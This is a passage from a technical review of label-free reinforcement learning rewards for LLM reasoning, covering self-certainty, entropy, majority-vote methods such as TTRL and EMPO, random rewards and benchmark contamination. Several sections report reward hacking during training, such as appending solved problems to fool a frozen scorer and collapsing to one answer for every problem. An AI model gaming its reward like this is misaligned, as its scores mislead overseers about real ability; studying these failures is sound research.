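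Zhao and colleagues emphasize the transfer from mathematics to code. Training with Intuitor on mathematics alone raised the 3B model's LiveCodeBench score from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas GRPO with the answer key slightly lowered it. On the two larger Qwen2.5 models and OLMo, the two methods scored within a point of each other on this benchmark. Intuitor's advantage was somewhat more consistent on CRUXEval-O, where it scored higher on four of the six models.

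The transfer also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. The 3B model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench with a penalty coefficient of 0.005, but 9.0% with 0.0001 and 8.1% with no penalty, which is below its score before training. MATH500 scores stayed between 59.8% and 61.8% throughout, so testing only on mathematics would not have revealed the difference.

Intuitor's original settings worked poorly when it was scaled up to Qwen2.5-7B. Even before training, the model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training with those settings made this worse. Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem. Intuitor failed on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy stayed near zero, probably because it couldn't handle the chat format.

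### How the responses changed

The 3B model's responses grew longer during training with Intuitor, and the increase was larger than under GRPO with the answer key. CRUXEval-O prompts ask for reasoning inside a structured block, but models trained with Intuitor often reasoned in ordinary prose first, then summarized it in the block. On LiveCodeBench, they tended to describe a plan before writing the program, while GRPO-trained models usually wrote code immediately.

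To see when this habit appeared, Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model on 3,200 programming problems and examined its answers to ten LiveCodeBench questions at successive stages. The model first learned to write valid code and only later added reasoning before it. They think that Intuitor favours explanations that make the model more certain of its own solution, and that these explanations lead to better answers.

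An explanation that restates a program is easy to predict, so it may raise average self-certainty whether or not the program works. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the late stage of training with a response from step 50 that contains a plan, a program and a function-by-function explanation. The program would crash on the first region in its input because it tries to unpack a single number into four variables. One example can't show how common such faulty programs are, and LiveCodeBench accuracy rose over the same training.

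Some of the improvement in code came from the model starting to attempt problems it had previously left blank. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the 3B model trained on mathematics returned the empty answer template at steps 0, 10 and 20, wrote a faulty program at step 30 and a correct one at step 40.

### Frozen and updated scorers

In Intuitor, the model being trained computes its own reward, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using a frozen copy of the starting model to score all responses, in smaller batches of 224 responses. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned at around step 100 to exploit the reward by appending a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Responses suddenly became much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable with the updated scorer.

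They conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. It isn't obvious why it would, since a solved problem is predictable text for the updated model too. The 7B model failed in much the same way when it drifted into unrelated problems, even with an updated scorer.

Later runs by other groups also count against the conclusion. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three models with Intuitor on MATH. All three improved at first and then declined. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while validation accuracy fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues had seen steady improvement on the same Llama model. In Lu's runs, even Llama's best checkpoint by validation accuracy averaged only 24.9% over 12 benchmarks, against 24.7% before training, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 24.0% to 34.5%. Zhang,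 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models on MATH with self-certainty and with entropy rewards, and performance generally began to fall after about 20 steps.

Differences in settings and training length may explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that tripling the learning rate on Qwen2.5-7B turned a stable run into one that declined after a short climb. An updated scorer may well delay exploitation but doesn't reliably prevent it.

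### Is self-certainty a better reward than entropy?

One argument for self-certainty is that it favours long responses less than other confidence measures do. Kang and colleagues plotted several measures against response length on LiveBench-Math, and longer responses scored higher on all of them except self-certainty. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) offers a likely reason why longer responses score higher on the other measures. Tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities than those near the start, so a long response contains a larger share of high-probability tokens.

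Kang and colleagues infer that a model can't manipulate self-certainty by writing longer but meaningless reasoning. The plot doesn't support this, because it shows responses from a model that was not trained to raise the score. Self-certainty is an average, so padding a response with predictable text can raise it, as happened in the frozen-scorer experiment. Padding improves a reward based on average token entropy in the same way.

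Lu and colleagues found a related weakness when they ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and rewarded only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth produced quick gains and then a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement and ended at about 60% validation accuracy. Padding a response with predictable text would mostly raise self-certainty at the top of the ranking, which may be why rewarding the most certain tokens worked less well.

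The second argument for self-certainty is stability. Under an entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B needed only a few updates before it produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. Zhao et al. then trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes through the data with each reward. Both runs reached a similar peak, but Intuitor stayed near it while the entropy run declined steadily and its responses grew longer. (Their printed formula for the entropy reward would reward *high* entropy, presumably a misprint, since the smaller model ended in repetition.) He et al. also saw a slower decline with self-certainty. However, the 1.5B model was an especially hard test for entropy because it repeated itself a lot before training.

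Self-certainty may favor repetitive text less than average log-probability does. Kang and colleagues looked at responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Average log-probability tended to rate these responses highly, while self-certainty rated them low. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The stability depends on how training uses the score. Zhao and colleagues also tried raising self-certainty directly, by adjusting the parameters to increase it on sampled text, much as EM-FT does with entropy. Accuracy rose and then collapsed. The gradient suggests a reason. *No Free Lunch* gives the derivative of self-certainty with respect to the logit of token *v* as

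$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \frac{1}{V}$$

For the distribution (0.6, 0.3998, 0.0001, 0.0001), a step along the self-certainty gradient raises the logits of both plausible tokens and lowers the other two. Minimizing entropy would lower the second token's logit, because its probability is below e to the power −*H*, here 0.51. The gradients also differ as one token takes all the probability. The entropy gradient fades to zero, whereas the self-certainty gradient approaches 1 − 1/*V* for that token and −1/*V* for each of the others. Directly optimizing self-certainty can therefore keep raising the score long after the model's choices have stopped changing. GRPO doesn't follow this gradient, because it uses self-certainty only to weight whole responses.

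Evidence from outside Intuitor is mixed. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) found that self-certainty correlated with accuracy better than log-probability, perplexity or entropy did. *IRIS* (2025), which trains image generators, also got better results with self-certainty than with entropy, but it rewarded *low* self-certainty. Self-certainty may thus be a good training signal even where greater confidence doesn't mean better output.

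## Rewarding agreement between answers

Agreement rewards depend only on final answers, while entropy and self-certainty are computed from token probabilities. Voting on final answers had already beaten self-certainty at choosing among 64 responses on MATH, so it was a natural candidate for a training signal. Padding a response can't raise an agreement reward, because extra text doesn't change the final answer. But a model can reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

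### Votes and meaning groups

Agreement rewards grew out of self-consistency, a way to choose a model's output without training the model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted the model to reason step by step, sampled varied responses, and picked the most common final answer. This beat step-by-step prompting with a single response on all four language models they tested.

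The vote estimates the total probability of each answer *a*, added up over every response that ends in it:

$$P(a\mid x) = \sum_{y:\ \mathrm{ans}(y)=a} \pi(y\mid x)$$

Suppose one response has probability 0.2 and ends in a wrong answer, while five others have probability 0.1 each and all end in the right one. The most probable response is wrong, but the right answer has a total probability of 0.5 and wins the vote.

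More responses make the vote more reliable only if the right answer is ahead. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, give a bound for that case. If there are *K* possible answers and the right one leads the runner-up by a margin Δ in probability, the chance that a vote over *G* responses picks a wrong answer is at most

$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

With two possible answers, one at 70% probability and the other at 30%, the bound is 0.28 for 16 responses and 0.006 for 64. More responses don't help if the right answer is the less likely one. For problems with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as the number of responses grows, the error rate approaches the share of problems on which the right answer has a probability below one half.

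A vote needs answers that a program can match. For answers in ordinary sentences, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed *semantic entropy*. They sample several texts, put two texts in the same group if each implies the other, and compute the entropy over groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x)$$

"408" and "The product is 408" are different texts, so they count separately in the entropy over responses. Semantic entropy groups them together because they have the same meaning. It is zero when all the responses mean the same thing, even if their wording differs.

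### TTRL

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote as a reward. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Training is otherwise ordinary GRPO. The model writes 64 responses to each problem. All 64 are used to find the majority answer, and 32 of them are used in the update.

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table gives pass@1 in per cent before and after training, with a separate training run for each benchmark.

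| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 / 40.2 | 35.6 / 68.1 | 46.7 / 83.4 | 29.1 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 / 23.3 | 34.8 / 56.6 | 60.5 / 80.5 | 31.8 / 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 / 46.7 | 57.8 / 69.1 | 82.3 / 89.3 | 48.1 / 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 / 10.0 | 23.3 / 32.3 | 48.6 / 63.7 | 30.8 / 34.1 |

Llama gained 15 points on MATH-500, although it had hardly improved under the entropy rewards of Agarwal and colleagues. Training on the test questions may account for part of that difference, but not all of it, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the benchmarks it had not trained on. Other models gained less. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct rose by 10 points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

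The gains on GPQA are small throughout. GPQA is multiple-choice, with only three wrong options per question, so a wrong answer can easily win a majority.

### How a model overtakes its first votes

Earlier self-training methods fixed the majority answers once and trained the model to reproduce them. Their natural ceiling was the accuracy of those answers, which a model would match exactly if it learned them perfectly. TTRL exceeded this ceiling on AMC, where the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its majority answers before training.

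Zuo and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that TTRL takes a new vote at every step. Suppose the right answer to a problem has probability 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.35. If the model trained on this problem alone, it would settle on the wrong answer. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on other problems may raise the right answer's probability to 0.45. The right answer then wins the next vote, and the reward favours it from then on. Majority accuracy rose along with average accuracy during training, as this account predicts.

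The second reason is the "lucky hit", in which the majority answer is wrong but a response with a different wrong answer still correctly earns zero. On AIME 2024, majority voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up just 16.6% of its predictions.

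The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Only about 13% of the model's attempts at these problems were correct, so giving every response a reward of zero would have been right about 87% of the time, and GRPO would have learned nothing from it. The errors are also especially harmful, because when the majority answer is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is wrong and any correct response earns a 0. If a sixth of the responses give the majority answer, GRPO assigns each of those an advantage of +2.24 and each of the others −0.45. When wrong answers are scattered, fewer responses are wrongly rewarded, but each of them is strongly reinforced.

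The old ceiling may also have been unusually low. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each part. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those in the middle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. The starting model was probably rambling past the answer or reaching the token limit before giving one, and a response without an answer can't be counted in a vote. On the hardest problems, where rambling matters less, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

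### One answer for every problem

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed the same reward at about the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and called it self-rewarded training (SRT). Their main experiments trained and tested on separate problems, and some runs were long enough to show how such training can end.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO on three sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from before 2024, and DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the starting accuracy with each training set. On MATH and the old AIME problems, it matched training with an answer key. On DAPO, its accuracy matched that of training with an answer key at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training with the key eventually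 reached, and then collapsed.

After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the model answered 1 to every problem. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote a single unrelated word and then a boxed 1. Agreement and the KL divergence from the starting model had both risen sharply just as accuracy fell. A model that always answers 1 gets a perfect agreement reward on every problem, whatever the correct answer is.

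A model trained with majority reward can still reason correctly before giving a wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority reward on science problems. In one response, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case in which a model computes 109 + 33 = 142 and concludes that the value is 0. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can earn it by changing only the last few tokens.

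Training on a small test set proved more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues applied SRT to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's answers became almost unanimous and its accuracy stayed high. They attribute this to the model quickly settling on an answer to each problem, after which all rewards are equal and learning stops. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the model still disagrees with itself, so the rewards keep pushing it towards a universal answer. On these small sets, majority-vote accuracy after training was only somewhat higher than that of the untrained model.

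They tried three ways of avoiding the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point. This does require some answers.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took majority answers from the starting model once and trained on those. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with SRT.
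- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model agreed with itself most. Accuracy held up through three passes over the data and came close to that of training on all of DAPO with the key. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from, so a longer run might still have collapsed.

The result with fixed labels seems to conflict with Zuo and colleagues' account of TTRL, in which new votes drive the improvement, but the two findings may be compatible. On unseen problems, a model can beat its old majority accuracy by learning a better general approach from labels that are mostly right. On the training problems, fixed labels reward the same wrong answers throughout, while new votes give the model a chance to correct them. Neither group ran the experiment that would separate these effects, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026)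 still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

### EMPO and the size of the group

A majority reward treats an answer that loses by one vote like an answer that nobody else gave. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduced a graded alternative, EMPO (entropy minimized policy optimization). It sorts the responses into meaning groups and rewards each response with its group's share of the total:

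$$r_i = p(c_i\mid x) \approx \frac{|c_i|}{G}$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the group that response *i* belongs to. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem whose correct answer is 15. Four responses give 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. EMPO's rewards for these answers are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 respectively, with a mean of 0.406 and a standard deviation of 0.121 across the eight responses. The table shows the resulting advantages alongside those from a majority reward and an answer key.

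| Final answer | Responses | Answer key | Majority reward | EMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.77 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.77 | −1.00 | −2.32 |

Both agreement rewards push the model towards 12, which is wrong. EMPO penalizes the correct runner-up, 15, much less and puts most of the penalty on the lone 9. This helps when the right answer is a close second but hurts when only one response has found it. EMPO is also less sensitive to chance. If one of the four responses that answered 12 had answered 15 instead, the two answers would have swapped advantages of +1 and −1 under the majority reward, but +0.77 and −0.26 under EMPO. When there are only two distinct answers and no tie, the methods give identical advantages, because GRPO rescales any two reward values to the same pair.

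*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewards should be graded because a vote discards most of the information in the responses. Its theorem is that a majority reward can't carry more information about correctness than the response itself does. The same is true of any reward computed from the response, including EMPO's, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either the majority reward or EMPO's.

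EMPO's average reward is the sum of the squared group shares, which is the probability that two randomly drawn responses have the same meaning. This is RLSC's objective applied to meanings instead of exact texts, which makes it usable for long solutions. Despite its name, EMPO doesn't minimize semantic entropy exactly, which would require the reward to be the logarithm of the share.

Zhang and colleagues skipped problems whose semantic entropy was very high or very low, to discourage the model from drifting towards confident wrong answers. They trained on 20,000 mathematics problems, with seven responses to each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with an answer key. The 1.5B version reached 42.1%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO with the key.

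They also trained general-purpose Qwen models on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics, where answers can be phrases or sentences. A separate 1.5-billion-parameter model judged whether two final answers meant the same, so the reward no longer came from the policy alone. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO with reference answers.

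Much of that gain was available without training. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained 7B model to 46.8%. They raised the untrained 3B model to 35.3%, slightly above the 34.1% it reached with EMPO. Without the examples, the untrained 3B model scored only 6.8%, worse than random guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

### Agreement along the path and across phrasings

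Two other methods use more than the final answers to measure agreement. The first is CoVo, from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). It splits a response into steps and, after each step, computes how probable each of the sampled final answers would be if the model had to answer immediately. *Consistency* is the share of these points where the response's own final answer is the most probable. *Volatility* is the position of the last point where another answer was ahead, divided by the number of points. If a response has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer leads at points 0, 1 and 3, its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.3.

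On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Volatility averaged 0.31 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. These differences are large, but they don't show how well the measures separate correct from incorrect responses to the *same* question.

CoVo represents each response as a vector whose length is the response's consistency and whose angle is its volatility. It adds the vectors for all responses with the same answer, then divides the length of the sum by the number of responses to get the reward. Rotating all the vectors by the same angle doesn't change the length of their sum, so a group in which every response wavers until late gets the same reward as an equally consistent group that settles early. Volatility also has no effect when an answer appears only once. The reward therefore depends mainly on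 consistency. CoVo also adds a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the responses varied.

In training, the extra detail made little difference. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo, 67.8% with TTRL's reward, and 67.4% with either EMPO or an answer key. The highest and lowest scores differ by four problems out of 500.

Co-rewarding rewards agreement between answers to two versions of the same problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each training problem, and the policy answers both versions. The majority answer to the reworded problem serves as the label for responses to the original, and vice versa. Answers that depend on incidental wording should therefore be rewarded less often.

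With MATH as the training set, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 50.2% on MATH500 with Co-rewarding, 46.8% with a plain majority reward and 47.0% with the answer key. Part of the improvement came from training on both versions of each question. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did that with the plain majority reward, the model scored 48.0%. For Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K, nearly all of the improvement came from using both versions. The model scored 89.8% when trained with the plain majority reward on the original questions, 93.5% with the same reward on both versions, and 93.7% with Co-rewarding.

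Rewarding a model for giving the same answer to two phrasings of a question doesn't stop it from giving one answer to every question, since always answering 0 also earns the reward. Training with this reward was stable on MATH but collapsed on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. A second variant takes the majority answer from a slowly updated copy of the policy. It remained stable on both sets and reached 80.6% on MATH500 after training on DAPO, six points below training with the answer key.

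### Where answers can't be compared

All these rewards need a way to decide whether two responses agree. In mathematics, this means extracting the final number or expression from each response and comparing the two. For short factual answers, a model has to judge whether the meanings match, and its mistakes become mistakes in the reward.

Programs are harder to compare, because no general procedure can decide whether two of them always behave alike. One can run both on the same inputs and compare their outputs, but this requires inputs that expose the errors. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method, PFPO, that uses self-consistency to produce test cases and then scores solutions on them. PFPO relies on stronger models to get started.

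Rewarding agreement doesn't work for essays or advice, because good essays on the same question may reach opposite conclusions and bad ones may share a cliché. It doesn't work for proofs either, because every attempt ends with the statement to be proved, so the final lines always agree. Certainty rewards can still be computed in these cases, though they may not be useful.

### How little of the network has to change

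Vakada and colleagues tested how much of a model TTRL needs to change. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters and added one trainable vector to the output of each of the model's 28 feed-forward blocks. Each vector has 3,584 numbers, for a total of 100,352 trainable parameters. A vector shifts its block's output by the same amount at every token of every problem. As in TTRL, the models trained on the test questions. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

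| Reward | Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| No training, majority vote | – | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Majority | 100,352 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Answer key | 100,352 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Majority | 7.6 billion | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Answer key | 7.6 billion | 87.9 | 85.1 |

With the majority reward, the small vectors achieved nearly all of the gain from full training on Qwen2.5-7B and more than four fifths of it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Memorized answers can't explain this, because the same vectors raised accuracy on 4,500 MATH problems that the models had never trained on, from 46.3% to 70.9% and from 52.5% to 75.4% respectively. A constant shift is unlikely to teach a model new mathematics. It could much more easily make the model favour something it already does on some attempts, such as working in orderly steps and finishing with a clear answer.

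Which parameters are trained matters as well as how many. Vakada and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, which modify a network's weight matrices, with exactly as many parameters as the vectors. The adapters did worse than the vectors on all six benchmarks.

Using the answer key made no clear difference when training the small vectors, but under full training it added 11 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score. So the close match that Zuo and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-Math-7B between TTRL and training on the real answers doesn't hold for every model. Some of the 11 points may come from memorization, since full training with the key shows the model the test answers.

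Vakada and colleagues then used the method on questions about images and sound, and checked by hand where the gains came from. On a set of audio questions, about two thirds of the improvement came from a single type of question about counting speech sounds. On MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people in a photograph, yet its overall score rose by almost four points. The behavior that ruined the long SRT runs can therefore develop on one type of question while average accuracy improves.

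## Where the first gains came from

If a model already has most of the ability before training, the reward may contribute very little. In mid-2025 several groups tested this on the models and benchmarks used in most of the experiments so far. They trained models with meaningless rewards, checked whether the models had already seen the test problems, retested the starting models, and measured how much of the improvement came from formatting.

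### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in five separate runs, changing only the rule for giving a reward of 1 or 0. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows each run's gain after 300 steps, in percentage points.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
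| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer at all in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewards based on the answer key, even though a coin flip carries no information about mathematics. Majority-vote rewards produced a gain of 27.1 points, 5.7 more than the coin flip. The 5.7 points are a better estimate of what the votes contributed than the full gain.

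The gain from random rewards mostly disappeared on new problems. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the answer key was clearly the best reward. Every other reward changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

It also failed to carry over to other model families. The two OLMo models that Shao and colleagues trained improved substantially only with the answer key, and Llama models stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong-label rewards. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it worked on the Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did nothing for the rest. That conflicts with the 15-point TTRL gain that Zuo and colleagues reported on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shao and colleagues used the original settings without tuning them for each new model, which may explain the difference.

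### What a random reward amplifies

Before training with these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It had no way to run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. Training with the format or wrong-label reward raised the share of responses with code to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, eventually to 95.6%. When the reward was based on correct answers, the share rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose.

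To test whether the code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made untrained models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6 points. They also trained with a format reward that gave no credit to responses containing Python, and the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B vanished. The wrong-label reward still worked under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. The model also reached 70.8% with random rewards, but using code in every response would have brought it only to 60.9% if its accuracy with code had stayed the same. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also made the model repeat itself less.

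Gains from training on wrong labels are easier to explain than gains from random rewards. A wrong majority answer is often close to the right one, so most of the reasoning behind it may be sound, and a response must give a readable answer to match it. With a random reward, every response has an average advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out.

They don't cancel because of GRPO's clipping. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and let ε be the limit, here 0.2. A positive advantage stops having any effect once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and a negative one stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Averaged over random rewards, the remaining push is

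$$\mu\cdot\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where μ is a positive constant. A token that has drifted too far gets pulled back towards its old probability. But a token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before anything pulled it down, and no probability can exceed 1. It can only be pulled up. A token that starts at 0.02 meets the downward pull at 0.024. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already does most.

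When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same kind of bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO, unlike the plain policy gradient, drifted towards the action that was initially more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy.

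This account also fits the results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The model wrote code in 92.2% of its responses but was right only 39.9% of the time when it did, against 61.5% when it didn't. Nearly all of its gain from the other rewards came from giving up code. A bias towards its dominant habit would have reinforced its use of code instead.

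Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a conjecture in the first version of the paper. In the February 2026 version, they make it the main explanation and add that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their results show that a gain on Qwen2.5-Math isn't enough to establish that a reward carried any information, though majority votes and confidence may still be useful as rewards.

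### Problems the model had already seen

Qwen2.5-Math may also have benefited from having already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and asked them to continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
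|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

One truncated problem ended at "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench.

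These figures are very strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the benchmark problems were in the pretraining text. They are weaker evidence that the model remembers the answers, because a model that recalls the rest of a question can still solve it by reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark problems, which it couldn't have done by only recalling answers.

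Wu and colleagues then built a benchmark that no model could have seen, *RandomCalculation*. A program generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. For an answer *a* and a correct value *b*, they used

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

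where ε is now just a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They trained on 700 problems and validated on 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with the correct reward and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong-label rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and hardly any on ten-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

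Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards. Contamination is a plausible explanation, but their experiment can't settle it, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model. The model may have no underused habit that would help with such arithmetic, in which case Shao and colleagues would predict the same failure even without contamination.

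*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better formatting or better reasoning would produce the same change, so the selection assumes part of what the study sets out to show.

Because of contamination, scores of Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 are now poor evidence that intrinsic rewards produce new reasoning ability. The gain that Vakada and colleagues found on 4,500 further MATH problems has the same weakness, because those problems come from the same public collection as MATH-500. However, Wu and colleagues did not test entropy or self-certainty as rewards. Some results also avoid the problem, such as the gains that Gao and colleagues found on a model pretrained without the benchmark problems.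 In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer the broader explanation that surprising results of this kind depend on how well the model already suits the task.

### Starting scores that were too low

Evaluation can understate an untrained model's ability. The program that extracts answers may miss one that isn't in the expected box, the token limit may cut off a long solution, or the sampling temperature may be wrong for the model. If training teaches the model to use the box and finish sooner, its score rises even though it solves no more problems.

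Chandak and colleagues checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's starting scores with Qwen's official figures or with standardized measurements from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the starting scores were too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured score.

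On MATH-500, the standardized score for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 64.3%, about 15 points above the score reported in *Spurious Rewards*. Other groups also reported low starting scores for this model. The last column of the table shows each final score minus 64.3.

| Training | Reported start | Final score | Final score minus 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key (Shao) | 49.4 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
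| Majority vote (Shao) | 49.4 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| Random reward (Shao) | 49.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Format reward (Shao) | 49.4 | 63.2 | −1.1 |
| TTRL | 46.7 | 83.4 | 19.1 |
| One-shot entropy minimization | 53.0 | 78.8 | 14.5 |
| RLSC | 51.4 | 72.6 | 8.3 |

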